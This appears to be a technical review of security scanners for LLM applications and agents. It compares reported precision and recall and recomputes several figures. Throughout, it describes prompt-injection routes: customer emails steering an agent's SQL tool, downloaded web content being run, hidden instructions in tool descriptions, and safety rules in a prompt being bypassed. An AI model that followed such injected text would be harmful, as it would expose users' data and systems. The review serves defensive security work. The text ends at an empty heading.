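Among flaws that let an attacker run code, TaintP2X found one more than LLMSmith, a tool from 2023. Its main advantage is that it covers more kinds of flaw, and it also found 9 of the 13 flaws that LLMSmith does not cover. This matters for the support assistant, whose flaw is SQL injection, but TaintP2X found only four of the seven SQL injection flaws in the collection.

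Also, 24 of the collection's 35 flaws come from three projects (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vanna), so the result may not apply to a company's own code.

The ranking of the two tools reverses in AgentFuzz's own test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues chose 20 popular open-source agents that offer a web service. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in them and raised no false alarms, since it reports a flaw only after its test code has reached the sink. LLMSmith found 10 of the 34 and raised 332 false alarms, so 97% of its reports were false, compared with a false-alarm rate of 13.7% on frameworks. LLMSmith links functions by matching their names, which produces many links that do not exist. Its list of sinks had only three functions, so it missed 16 flaws, and it missed nine more because Python often decides only at run time which function to call.

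AgentFuzz's reported recall of 97% is weak evidence that it misses few flaws, because AgentFuzz itself found almost all of the 35 flaws used to calculate it. Better evidence comes from the researchers' manual check of 83 sinks that AgentFuzz had passed as safe, one of which was exploitable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws among the roughly 800 sinks it cleared, and its recall would be near 77%, although a single case is too little for a reliable estimate.

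Running the agents also takes effort, as AgentFuzz needed about three and a half processor hours and manual preparation for each one. But it also tested a defence that code scanners cannot detect, which is safety rules that developers write into the prompt. The prompt in Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, instructed the model to reject risky requests. The researchers could still exploit all 34 flaws, though 14 required prompt injection. It is therefore right for a scanner not to count prompt instructions as a defence.

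### Fewer false alarms, fewer real finds

He et al. also ran TaintP2X on 4,772 public projects with some of its steps switched off. The first five columns below come from their results. The last column is the number of real flaws before the model's review minus the number that remain after it.

| Steps in use | Reports | Real flaws | Precision | Missed flaws, as published | Real flaws lost, by subtraction |
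|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation | 218 | 79 | 36% | not given | – |
| Propagation, wrappers | 263 | 95 | 36% | not given | – |
| Propagation, path review | 111 | 69 | 62% | 0 | 10 |
| Propagation, wrappers, path review | 132 | 85 | 64% | 0 | 10 |
| All steps, including the check on prompts | 114 | 78 | 68% | 4 | 17 |

Recognising wrappers finds 16 more real flaws at the same precision, so it is worthwhile. The model's review nearly doubles precision, from 36% to 68%, but reduces the number of real flaws found from 95 to 78. The published count of four missed flaws does not match this drop. If 95 of the 263 reports were real and 78 survived, the review dismissed 17 real flaws, or 18%. The other 13 seem to have been counted as correctly dismissed false alarms, since the count of those is too high by exactly 13. The researchers may have reclassified some reports during the study, but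 then the precision in the upper rows would be wrong.

Adding the check on prompts removed 11 false alarms from the results, but also 7 real flaws. A team that can spend a few minutes on each report would probably do better without it.

Three security experts audited 100 of the model's decisions, and their agreement with it was high (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect). That is hard to reconcile with the table, in which about one verdict in five is wrong.

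### The scan of public projects

He and colleagues started with 41,266 GitHub projects that both call a model and contain a dangerous function, and kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 of them. Of these paths, 74 led to functions that run code or commands, 15 to files, 9 to web requests, 2 to email and 1 to a database.

The researchers reported 40 of the paths to the projects' developers, who confirmed 7 and had fixed 5 by publication. They did not report the rest, mainly because a warning already existed, the damage would be slight, or the code was only a test or demonstration. More than 7 of the 40 may be real vulnerabilities, since maintainers of free software often leave reports unanswered.

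Only 1.6% of the projects had a reported path, whereas AgentFuzz found flaws in 14 of its 20 agents. The gap is partly due to the choice of programs. The 20 agents were large, popular and built to take actions, while a project in the bigger pool might call a model in one source file and open a file in another, with no connection between the two. TaintP2X also misses flaws in code that a program generates or loads while it runs, which is common in LLM applications, and in any language other than Python, according to He and colleagues.

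### Which parts of a prompt reach the answer

TaintP2X treats a prompt as controllable if any part of it comes from outside. Some of its alarms will be false, because a model may copy one part of its prompt into the answer, condense another and ignore the rest. Xu and colleagues used a method they call PRISM to study how content passes from the prompt to the answer.

The researchers studied placeholders, the slots in a prompt that a program fills at run time. In the support assistant, the help pages and the email are placeholders. They took public Python programs, had an agent rebuild each prompt with plausible values, and ran the prompts, which gave 8,119 pairs of a placeholder and an answer. Three models from different companies then gave each pair one or more of 25 labels, which range from word-for-word copying through paraphrase and summary to a bare yes or no, and then to no visible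 effect. In 7% of the pairs, none of the placeholder's content reached the answer.

To test whether the labels help a scanner, the researchers listed 353 pairs of a placeholder and a sink from 62 files that contain a dangerous function. Human reviewers judged that an attacker's text could get from the placeholder to the sink in 110 of the pairs. The table gives precision, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of the two). Where the researchers tried four models, it shows the one with the highest F1.

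| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every answer as tainted by every placeholder | 31% | 100% | 48% |
| Ask a model directly whether the text gets through | 58% | 68% | 63% |
| PRISM | 73% | 94% | 82% |

Treating everything as tainted produces 243 false alarms, while PRISM produces about 39, judging by its figures. The labels can explain only a small part of that improvement. PRISM uses them to discard placeholders that have no effect on the answer, and at most 38 of the 243 false alarms involved a placeholder with such a label. The rest of the reduction must have come from the next step, in which a model reads the code and decides whether the answer can reach the sink. Xu and colleagues did not test that step by itself, so the value of the labels remains uncertain.

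Discarding placeholders is also risky in security work, because the labels describe what a model does with ordinary text, and an attacker writes text that the model will not ignore. A help page about returns normally has no effect on the support assistant's SQL query, so PRISM might label it as ignored and drop the path. An outsider who could edit the page could then add an injection that the analysis would miss. In the study's data, reviewers judged that 4 of 30 combinations with a placeholder labelled "Ignored" could still carry an attack.

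The labels may be more useful for ranking alarms. An attacker's text could reach the sink in 85% of combinations when the answer contained program code, and in none when the answer was a general summary. A team with too many alarms could start with those where the answer contains code.

The sample also casts doubt on TaintP2X's scan. Of the 62 files, 22 were vulnerable, and 7 of those ran SQL that the model had influenced. TaintP2X reported one such path in 4,772 projects. The two collections differ, and the 50-star threshold may have removed many small database assistants, but TaintP2X also missed three of seven known SQL flaws, so it probably missed others in the scan.

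Xu and colleagues also tried PRISM on six known flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant written in TypeScript. PRISM flagged all six vulnerable versions and none of the six repaired ones. The researchers could reproduce only these six of the prompt injection flaws in OpenClaw's records on the two models they used, because newer safety training had blocked the others. A vulnerability label can therefore become outdated when a company changes its model, even if the code stays the same.

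### Models that filter scanner reports

Other researchers have used models to filter reports on ordinary software, and they face the same trade-off between keeping false alarms and discarding real flaws. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran four scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,325 of which are safe. At least one of them flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. One safe program stores a user's text under one key, then runs a command with harmless text fetched from another. CodeQL and Semgrep both flagged it because they did not keep the two keys apart.

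Xiong and Zhang then had agents review the alarms. The best combination, SWE-agent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, cut the share of safe programs still flagged to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%. It dismissed 1.1% of SQL injection flaws and 2.4% of command injection flaws, but 77% of the cases of weak cryptography, which it tended to regard as bad practice rather than as a vulnerability.

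On real Java projects, the choice of model changed the trade-off between recognising false alarms and keeping real flaws. With GPT-5, an agent called OpenHands recognised 28 of 30 false alarms but also dismissed 12 of 18 real flaws. With a DeepSeek model, the same agent dismissed no real flaws but recognised only 12 of 31 false alarms. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on both measures.

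Letting the model explore the code seems to matter more than giving it more text. On 50 alarms from C and C++ projects, SWE-agent recognised 95.5% of the false ones. The same model recognised 36% when it received all the files that the agent had opened but could answer only once.

*QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) lost far fewer real flaws on the same benchmark. Having a model review Semgrep's reports cut false alarms from 560 to 64, while recall fell by 3.1%. The system was almost perfect on weak cryptography, where Xiong and Zhang's agent had dismissed most of the real flaws. The prompts may explain the difference, since QASecClaw's tell the model which type of flaw to look for and how to reason about it. Xiong and Zhang found that their agents often judged a different problem from the one the scanner had reported.

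| Experiment | Code | False alarms | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Public LLM applications | 168 before, 36 after | 17 of 95 |
| Xiong and Zhang | Java benchmark | 98.3% of safe programs before, 6.3% after | 314 of 1,411 |
| Ameen and colleagues | Java benchmark | 560 before, 64 after | Recall fell by 3.1% |

TaintP2X looks only for injection flaws, which Xiong and Zhang's agent seldom dismissed, and still lost 18% of them. Real projects are messier than benchmark programs, and a model's answer is harder to reason about than input from a web form. A filter for LLM applications should therefore move doubtful reports down the list rather than delete them. QASecClaw sensibly keeps a report whenever the model crashes, times out or returns something unreadable, but this does not help when the model confidently gives the wrong verdict.

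### What commercial scanners cover

GitHub has so far concentrated on the model's input. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0* (2026), the release notes for July, describes a new check for JavaScript and TypeScript that flags user text flowing into the system prompt. CodeQL also now recognises more functions in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google libraries as taking a prompt. Users of GitHub's code scanning service get each new version automatically, according to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026).

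This check treats the prompt as the sink, so it doesn't cover the dangerous step in the support assistant, which is what the code does with the model's output. A developer could satisfy the check by moving the customer's email from the system prompt to a separate user message. That is good practice, but line 5 would still run whatever SQL the model wrote.

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, claims much wider coverage. Green and Shah's *Detect vulnerabilities in LLM applications with Datadog's AI-native SAST* lists detections for all ten entries of OWASP's 2026 list, in six programming languages. The static application security testing (SAST) scanner uses language models to reason about code, then verifies its candidate findings separately. Its detection for improper output handling covers the flaw on line 5.

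Green and Shah explain three of the detections with examples. For prompt injection, the scanner follows a web request into a prompt. For excessive agency, it looks for agents that receive powerful tools, such as a command shell, without a check on who is asking. For hidden context exposure, it looks for code that writes the system prompt to a log. Some of the other detections are narrower than the OWASP entries they fall under. Under misinformation, for example, the scanner flags programs that show a model's text without a disclaimer, but it cannot tell whether the text is true.

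The prompt injection example would apply to almost any chatbot, because chatbots pass the user's words to a model. This would produce the flood of alerts that Schneider warned about, and Green and Shah give no precision or recall figures to show how well the verification step limits it. A buyer can get a first impression of a scanner by running it on both versions of the support assistant. A useful scanner should flag the line that runs SQL written by the model, but not the version that accepts only an order number.

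## Tests of static analysis on tools, permissions and chains of tools

A scanner that treats a model's output as untrusted can still miss a dangerous tool in an agent, because the model chooses the tool at run time and no line of the program calls it. Scanners designed for agents therefore assume that the model may call any tool the code offers it. In tests run by their own developers, these scanners find far more flaws than ordinary scanners. In an outside test on two agents, one of them, Agent Audit, found three confirmed flaws in one agent and none in the other.

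### Tool choice at run time

Suppose that the shop turns its support assistant into an agent. It drops the fixed sequence of steps and gives the model two tools (simplified):

```
@tool
def query_orders(sql):
    """Look up a customer's order."""
    return db.execute(sql)

@tool
def send_reply(address, text):
    """Send an email to a customer."""
    mail.send(address, text)

agent = Agent(model=MODEL, instructions=INSTRUCTIONS,
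              tools=[query_orders, send_reply])
agent.run(inbox.next().body)
```

The `@tool` marker registers a function with the agent framework, which sends the model the function's name, its arguments and its description in triple quotation marks, but not its code. The model returns a tool name and argument values, and the framework runs that function. The customer's email can therefore still influence what reaches `db.execute`, but no statement in the program passes the email to it. An analyser that follows function calls finds `agent.run` and, separately, a function with no caller.

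Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) call such links agent dependencies in *AgentFlow* and note that TaintP2X does not analyse them. These dependencies arise from the list `tools=[...]`, from handoffs, in which one agent passes its work to another, and from memory that several agents share. Since the model's choices vary from run to run, an analyser cannot predict the order of calls, so Wang and colleagues record every transfer that the program permits. Some of these transfers will never happen in normal use, which causes false alarms, but an attacker who controls the email may be able to trigger one that the developer never expected.

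Much of an agent's power also comes from settings rather than code. An agent that uses MCP servers usually has a settings file like this invented one:

```
{"mcpServers": {
  "files":  {"command": "npx", "args": ["file-server", "/"]},
  "orders": {"command": "npx", "args": ["orders-server"],
             "env": {"DB_PASSWORD": "summer2026"}}}}
```

The `/` gives the file server access to the whole disk, and the last line contains a database password in plain text. The file contains no program code, so a scanner that looks only for dangerous function calls will not flag it.

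### Agent Audit

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source scanner that reads both the Python code and the settings. The scanner solves the missing-caller problem by treating every function's arguments as untrusted. In the shop's agent, `sql` is a source and `db.execute` is a sink, so the scanner can report `query_orders` without knowing what calls it.

Agent Audit gives each report a confidence score. A flaw inside a tool starts at 0.90 and one in an ordinary function at 0.55, because a tool's arguments come from the model. Agent Audit recognises tools by 12 patterns, such as the `@tool` marker. It marks reports that score at least 0.92 for immediate action, those from 0.60 as warnings and those from 0.30 as information, and hides the rest. When it finds a sanitiser, it multiplies the score by 0.20, so a flaw in a tool drops from 0.90 to 0.18 and is hidden.

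That is a large reduction in score for some of the sanitisers on its list, such as Python's `isinstance()`, which checks only a value's type. The SQL that a model writes is always a string, so checking that `sql` is a string would not reduce the danger, but it would make the warning disappear unless another adjustment raised the score again.

The taint analysis also stops at function boundaries. If `query_orders` passed its argument to a helper that ran the query, Agent Audit would not connect the argument to the query. It could still report the helper, because it treats the helper's own argument as untrusted, but only as information, at 0.55.

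Two other parts of Agent Audit do not need taint analysis. One looks for passwords and access keys, using more than 40 text patterns and a randomness test that screens out placeholders. The other parses nine formats of MCP settings and checks them for over-broad file access, servers from unverified sources, secrets in environment variables, and missing sandboxes or authentication. It should therefore flag both problems in the shop's settings file. Agent Audit can also warn when two servers offer tools with confusingly similar names, or when a tool's description contains instructions aimed at the model.

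Zhang, Nian and Zhao built a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known flaws and compared Agent Audit with Semgrep and the Python code scanner Bandit.

| Scanner | Found | Missed | False alarms | Published recall | Recall on all 42 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 | 29.7% | 26.2% |

The flaws Bandit found and those it missed add up to 37, so its published recall leaves out five flaws. If those five count as misses, Bandit's recall is only slightly higher than Semgrep's.

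The mix of flaws matters more. Of the 42 flaws, 10 are in MCP settings, which neither of the other tools examines, and 12 are exposed credentials, of which Semgrep found one. If those groups do not overlap, 20 flaws remain, mostly in code. Agent Audit found 19 of these and Semgrep nine, which is still a clear lead, but about twofold rather than the published fourfold. A company that already runs Semgrep and a separate scanner for exposed credentials would gain less than the published result suggests, and about half of its gain would come from the checks on MCP settings.

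The researchers who wrote Agent Audit's rules also chose the samples and labelled the flaws. Because most of the 22 samples were flawed, the test also gives little indication of how often the tool would raise false alarms in an ordinary program, where nearly all the code is safe. All six false alarms came from safe MCP settings that resembled risky ones.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran Agent Audit on two large open-source programs: Langflow, a tool for building agents, and Aider, a coding agent. They checked the reports by hand.

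| Tool | Confirmed flaws in Langflow | Confirmed flaws in Aider |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 0 | 3 |
| AgentFuzz | 3 | 0 |
| AgentLens | 11 | 8 |

Agent Audit's false alarms included dummy keys in test files, which its secret scanner is supposed to play down. Lv and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, AgentLens, which attacks the running agent and so naturally does well when the test is whether a flaw causes harm at run time. A settings file that grants too many permissions might not meet that test but still deserve attention. Even so, Agent Audit had no confirmed flaws in Aider, where other tools found some, and that is far from 95% recall. AgentFuzz, which had done well on the agents chosen for its own evaluation, also failed on Aider, where none of its 30 test messages reached a dangerous function.

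Static analysers can also be weak on JavaScript and TypeScript, which many MCP servers use. Agent Audit checks code in these languages only by matching text patterns. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a different static analyser caught both deliberately vulnerable Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, which its parser could not handle properly. Running those seven in a sandbox exposed all of them.

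### Agent rules for ordinary scanners

A company could instead keep its existing scanner and add rules for agents. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, tested this on the personal assistant OpenClaw. They collected 446 published security advisories for which they could recover the code from before the fix. They used the 229 published before 1 April 2026 to write ClawAudit, a set of 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL rules. They collected the other 217 only after finishing the rules and ran the test on them once, which is much fairer than using a benchmark the rule writers had already seen.

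| Scanner | Standard rules | With ClawAudit's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The percentages are shares of the 217 later advisories. Together, the two scanners with their standard rules caught only 31.3%. Those rules look for what web applications do, such as putting a form field into a web page, but OpenClaw's flaws are mostly failures to limit what the agent may reach. In the full collection, 15 advisories concern symbolic links, which are files that point to other files and can lead an agent out of its permitted folder. Semgrep's standard rules caught none of these, while ClawAudit's rules caught 13.

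Many of the new rules flag missing checks, such as when a function opens a file without checking that the path stays inside the workspace. Such rules cannot detect checks made elsewhere in the program, and many of them classify a variable as attacker-controlled based on its name. When the researchers scanned the current version of OpenClaw, Semgrep with the new rules produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL 3,756. The researchers checked 25 findings from each tool, and 6 of the 50 were correct, a precision of 12%.

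The large number of findings also casts some doubt on the recall. A scanner got credit for an advisory if it flagged anything in a file that the repair had changed, even if the finding was unrelated to the flaw. If each of the 3,473 findings were in a different file, they would cover about a fifth of OpenClaw's 16,433 files. At that rate, a repair that changed three files would include a flagged one about half the time by chance. The true recall is therefore probably lower than 67% and 75%. The standard rules were scored the same way, so their true recall is, if anything, even lower than the poor result reported.

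All six correct findings came from narrow rules, such as one for error messages that reveal internal details and one for sandboxes that are off by default. The broadest rules produced the most reports but no correct findings in the sample. A team that adopts rules like these should begin with the narrow ones.

Some flaws leave no pattern in the code for a rule to match. For example, code with an incomplete list of forbidden network addresses looks the same as code with a complete one. Recall on incomplete lists rose only to 38% with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL.

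### Graphs of agents and their tools

AgentFlow reconstructs the links that the framework creates. It recognizes 143 constructs from five frameworks, including tool markers, handoffs and shared memory, and turns them into a graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memories and approval rules. For the shop's agent, the graph would contain an arrow from the agent to `query_orders` because the agent's list of tools includes it. AgentFlow reports a risk if text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the agent supplies the tool's arguments.

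Among 5,399 public agent programs, it reported 238 (4.4%) with at least one such path. The most common danger was a tool that sends something to the outside (129 programs), followed by file access (74), SQL (42) and running code or commands (41). Some programs have more than one kind.

Two of the researchers checked 100 reports and judged 73 correct. Of the 27 they judged false alarms, 25 followed a real path to a tool they considered harmless. Thirteen of those tools only read files, seven ran read-only SQL, and five were restricted calculators. That judgement is too lenient for an agent that can also send messages, because it could send out what it reads, and read-only access would not protect the support assistant from this either. Up to 20 of the 27 could be real leaks, depending on what else those agents can do, and checking one tool at a time cannot show whether they are.

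The researchers also checked 100 agents that have powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found that it had missed a risk in nine of them. Most of these nine used their own wrappers or attached tools while running. If many more such agents went unreported than reported, a 9% rate could amount to more missed risks than AgentFlow found.

### A secret that passes between two tools

Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, look for dangers that no single tool contains. Their own example is an agent with a news tool and a tool that saves the user's settings (simplified here):

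```
STATE = {"lang": "en"}

@tool
def get_news(topic):
    """Fetch headlines on a topic."""
    STATE["token"] = os.getenv("NEWS_API_TOKEN")
    return fetch(NEWS_URL, topic, key=STATE["token"])

@tool
def sync_prefs():
    """Save the user's preferences."""
    post(PREFS_URL, STATE)
```

`get_news` reads an access token, stores it in `STATE`, and sends it to the news service, which needs it. `sync_prefs` is meant to send `STATE` to the service that stores preferences. If a user asks for the news and then asks to save the settings, the preferences service receives the token, which it should not have. This leak requires no unusual request or prompt injection. The token also never reaches the model, because the tool descriptions and results the model receives don't mention one.

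This is a case of capability laundering, in which an agent can do something dangerous that is missing from all of its tools' descriptions. The term also covers a single tool whose code does things missing from its description. Surveys of public tools show that such mismatches are fairly common. ACaM analyzes the code, so a misleading description does not affect its assessment of what a tool does.

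ACaM draws a graph with one kind of node for the parts of the program (the main loop, each tool, shared helper functions and the model) and another for the channels that carry data, such as shared variables, files, network requests and environment variables. The example has four channels: the environment variable with the token, `STATE`, and the two web requests. The graph shows that `get_news` writes to `STATE` and `sync_prefs` reads from it.

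ACaM first labels each channel public, internal or secret. Fixed rules label `NEWS_API_TOKEN` secret because of its name, the web requests public because outsiders can influence them, and `STATE` internal. A language model may raise a label but not lower it. ACaM then examines the parts of the program that write to a channel before those that read from it. When it finds that `get_news` puts the token into `STATE`, it raises the label of the token's entry to secret, and from then on it treats `sync_prefs` as reading a secret. It labels each entry in `STATE` separately, so the language setting stays internal.

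ACaM fills in 19 standard properties for each part of the program, including whether it reads a secret, runs generated code or may leak a secret. Static analysis fills in the properties that the code alone determines. For example, it finds that `get_news` reads a secret, and ACaM locks that answer. Whether sending the token to the news service is a leak depends on what the service is for, so the model makes that judgment, and here its answer is no. For `sync_prefs`, the answer to the leak question is no unless `get_news` writes a secret into `STATE`. ACaM stores that condition and checks it once it has the answers for the whole program. The condition holds, so the answer becomes yes, and a search of the graph returns the full route from the environment variable to the preferences service.

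The model's answers must not override facts that ACaM found in the code, and ACaM enforces this by repeating the static analysis after each answer. The model still decides some important questions, however. A tampered news tool could send the token to a lookalike address, and the model would record no leak if it mistook that address for the real news service. The model also reviews the initial list of channels and may remove entries as false alarms. A channel removed by mistake could be lost before the code analysis has established any facts about it.

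### How well ACaM did

Santra and colleagues tested ACaM on 24 agents whose correct answers they had worked out by hand. Ten were real public agents, and the other 14 were copies of those ten with one or two leaks added. ACaM scored a macro-F1 of 98.3%, which is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, with rare answers counting as much as common ones. With the model switched off, ACaM scored 93.4%. Models that read the code without ACaM scored 81.4%, even when the researchers picked the best of 12 set-ups for each agent.

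Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the static analysis, which costs nothing per scan and takes about five seconds. The model adds about five points, at an average of $0.77 and 57 seconds per agent. It helped most on the copies with planted leaks.

A second test measured how well each method reconstructed the planted leaks. The researchers split each leak into seven facts, including where the secret comes from, which functions it passes through and how it gets out. A method got one point for each correct fact and half a point for each partly correct one, and its score for the leak was the total divided by seven.

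| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| ACaM | 0.980 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.903 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0.888 |
| Pysa | 0.342 |
| Semgrep | 0.265 |
| Pysa with a stand-in for the model | 0.225 |

Pysa's and Semgrep's scores differed sharply depending on how the secret leaked. In the three agents whose only planted leak was a tool that posted the secret straight to an outside address, Pysa scored 0.929 each time and Semgrep between 0.786 and 0.857. When the secret left only through a tool's answer to the model, Pysa never scored above 0.5. Ordinary scanners can thus find a leak that stays in ordinary code, but they lose track of it once the model takes over. Replacing the model with a stand-in that passes everything through lowered Pysa's average score.

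The gap between ACaM and the models is narrower. Sonnet matched ACaM on four of the 14 agents, although the comparison again used Sonnet's best prompt each time. The models usually named the right secret and the right exit but left out steps between them, which matter to a team that needs to know where to cut the path. They failed on the sequence of functions 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM.

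Only two of the 14 agents contained a leak that passed through shared state or a separate process, as in the news example. ACaM scored 1.000 on both, and the models scored between 0.857 and 1.000. That is thin evidence for the ability that sets ACaM apart. The researchers also planted the leaks themselves, in copies of only ten programs.

They then ran ACaM on 43 public agents without planting anything. It found 123 paths that run code or expose credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all of them exist in the code. It also found about 1,800 less severe paths. Of these, 1,692 concern indirect prompt injection, about 39 per agent, and they mostly reflect the fact that agents read web pages and other outside text, which developers already know. The only check on these paths was by a language model, Sonnet 4.6, which approved more than 98% of them. ACaM uses the same model by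 default, so the check may share its mistakes.

Better evidence comes from ten attacks that the researchers carried out on their own copies of nine agents, using invented data. Six ran code that the attacker chose. The other four either obtained other customers' records or planted text that other agents or users later received. Three attacks assume that the attacker can already write to a file on the same machine or in a shared folder. In two of those, the agent runs the attacker's code at startup, before it calls any model, so a more careful model would not prevent them.

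The other attacks depend on the model. All of them worked against a small model with little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused crude attempts, but subtler ones worked. Santra and colleagues did not test stronger models, some of which resist injection much better. Some of these attacks might therefore be harder to carry out against a company using a newer model, although the path in the code would remain.

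ACaM analyses only Python code. It cannot analyse compiled components, remote services whose code it does not have, programs that rewrite themselves, or deliberately disguised code. It marks what it cannot resolve as unknown rather than safe, which is the right choice for a security tool. However, if a program assembles a file path while running, ACaM cannot determine which file the program will open and labels the contents internal, so it can miss a tool that reads a password file this way.

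ACaM also never lowers a label because of a sanitiser, since whether a check makes data safe depends on where the data ends up. Agent Audit does, applying a discount of 80%. ACaM will therefore repeat some alarms after a developer has fixed the problem, while Agent Audit may stop reporting a problem that is still there.

### Chains in real agents

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such chains are common. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step suits the request, but together they let whoever wrote the web page run code on the user's machine.

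ChainFuzzer starts with tools whose arguments can reach a dangerous function and works backwards to the tools that could pass data to them. One tool may pass data to another directly, as when a search returns an address for a download tool, or through storage, as when a later tool reads the downloaded file. ChainFuzzer extracted 2,388 possible chains from 20 open-source agents with 998 tools. Wu and colleagues checked some of the chains by hand and found 91.5% of those correct at every link. Running the agents confirmed 365 flaws, and 302 of them (83%) needed more than one tool.

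A scanner that checked those agents' tools one at a time could still have flagged the last tool in many of the chains, because ChainFuzzer starts by finding that tool. The full chain shows how an outsider can reach it. Several chains may end in the same tool, so a developer might remove many of the 302 flaws by restricting a few tools.

*My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that, like the news example, has no such dangerous last tool. Anthropic's MCP server for the version-control system Git has one tool that adds a file to the next saved version and another that displays the changes waiting to be saved. The first tool did not check that the file belonged to the project. An attacker who influenced the agent could have it add a file of passwords from elsewhere on the disk, and the second tool would then display the contents.

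Huang and colleagues define a tool as faulty if it can reach something outside its scope. Formally, tool *t* is faulty if Reach(*t*) ⊄ B(*t*), where Reach(*t*) is everything that an attacker's choice of arguments can make it read or write, and B(*t*) is everything that its description and set-up justify. Static analysis can help determine Reach(*t*), but B(*t*) depends on what the tool is meant to do. For example, a general file tool may rightly open any file, while a Git tool should stay in its project.

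The MCP-FSD system uses static analysis only to pick candidates. A model reads the server's code and flags places where an argument reaches a file operation without a proper check. MCP-FSD then estimates the tool's scope, puts a fake credential outside it and runs the tool three times. The attack must reveal the credential without a sandbox, normal use must work in a sandbox limited to the estimated scope, and the attack must fail in that sandbox. In its tests, 150 cases passed all three runs. These results are much stronger evidence than scanner reports, but a model drafts the scope, and a wrong estimate could class a permitted file as forbidden. The tests also begin with the harmful call, so they do not show how easily an attacker could get an agent to make it.

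MCP-FSD excludes servers that run on someone else's machines because it can't read their code or start them. ACaM also treats these servers as black boxes. If the shop's agent used such a server, the shop could still limit the server's access by giving it a database account that can read only the orders table and no tokens for anything else.

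## Scans of public agent tools and of AI-written code

An ordinary code scanner flagged 7% of the more popular MCP servers in 2025. In 2026, a checker that compares each tool's description with its code found a mismatch in about 10% of tools. The second figure is better supported because researchers checked 400 of the verdicts by hand. Researchers can test model-written programs more strictly by attacking them. In one such experiment, a scanner's warnings were hardly better than chance at identifying the insecure programs.

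### An ordinary scanner on MCP servers

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 open-source MCP servers, 343 from the official MCP list and 1,556 by searching GitHub for code that imports the MCP libraries. They then dropped every project with fewer than ten stars, to exclude toy projects, which left 583 servers to scan. SonarQube, a general-purpose static analyser, reported 277 vulnerabilities in 42 of them (7.2%).

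Half of the flagged servers exposed credentials, such as keys for OpenAI or Google services written into a file. The other reports included missing access control and weak checks on encrypted connections. None of the eight categories covers a model's output reaching a database or a shell, so this count would not include the flaw on line 5 of the support assistant.

The reports were also concentrated in a few projects. Only five servers had more than five reports each, so those five account for at least 92 of the 277. All five are larger products with MCP added as an extra feature. Of their reports, 85% concern deployment settings in YAML files, so a company would learn little from them about how risky agent tools are.

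In the study by Hasan and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled 75 SonarQube issues by type, 25 of them vulnerabilities, and compared their labels with those of a panel of language models. The labels matched on all 25 vulnerabilities. This shows that the categories are sound, but not that the reported vulnerabilities are real, because a false alarm about an exposed password would also be labelled "credential exposure". The researchers do not report SonarQube's precision.

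The researchers also ran mcp-scan, a scanner made for MCP, which reads the tool descriptions that a running server offers. It looks for tool poisoning, in which a description contains hidden instructions to the model. Because each server needs its own installation and credentials, they drew a random sample of 83, and 73 scans succeeded. The scanner flagged four servers, which gives the published rate of 5.5%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. While setting up the servers, the researchers noticed problems that mcp-scan had missed, including a server for Apple's Notes app that needs access to the whole disk.

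These 583 servers are a small, selected sample of the available servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) counted 67,057 servers across public registries in mid-2025, although *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that low-value entries inflate such listings. Choosing servers by stars may not produce a more secure sample. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You*, a security vendor's analysis of 9,695 servers, found that popularity and activity are unreliable guides to security and that servers with a verification badge had nearly as many security issues as those without. Hasan and colleagues, by contrast, found no vulnerabilities in the 61 official servers they scanned. The two studies used different scanners and different definitions of a vetted server, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

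### Agent skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covers skills collected from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent Claude Code. The researchers removed duplicates, skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions and skills not written in English, which left 31,132. Using an analysis that relied partly on language models, they reported high-severity findings in 5.2% of these, or about 1,600 skills.

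The collection contained 3,574 scripts, so at most 11% of these skills came with one. The rest were plain English, so an ordinary code scanner would have had nothing to analyze in them.

The researchers also excluded 7,353 skills, 17.3% of the initial crawl, because their repositories no longer existed. They warn that platforms and users probably remove malicious skills more often than harmless ones, which would make the 5.2% share with high-severity findings too low. The effect is probably modest, since the share would have been about 6% even if the deleted skills had been twice as likely to have such findings.

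### Descriptions that do not match the code

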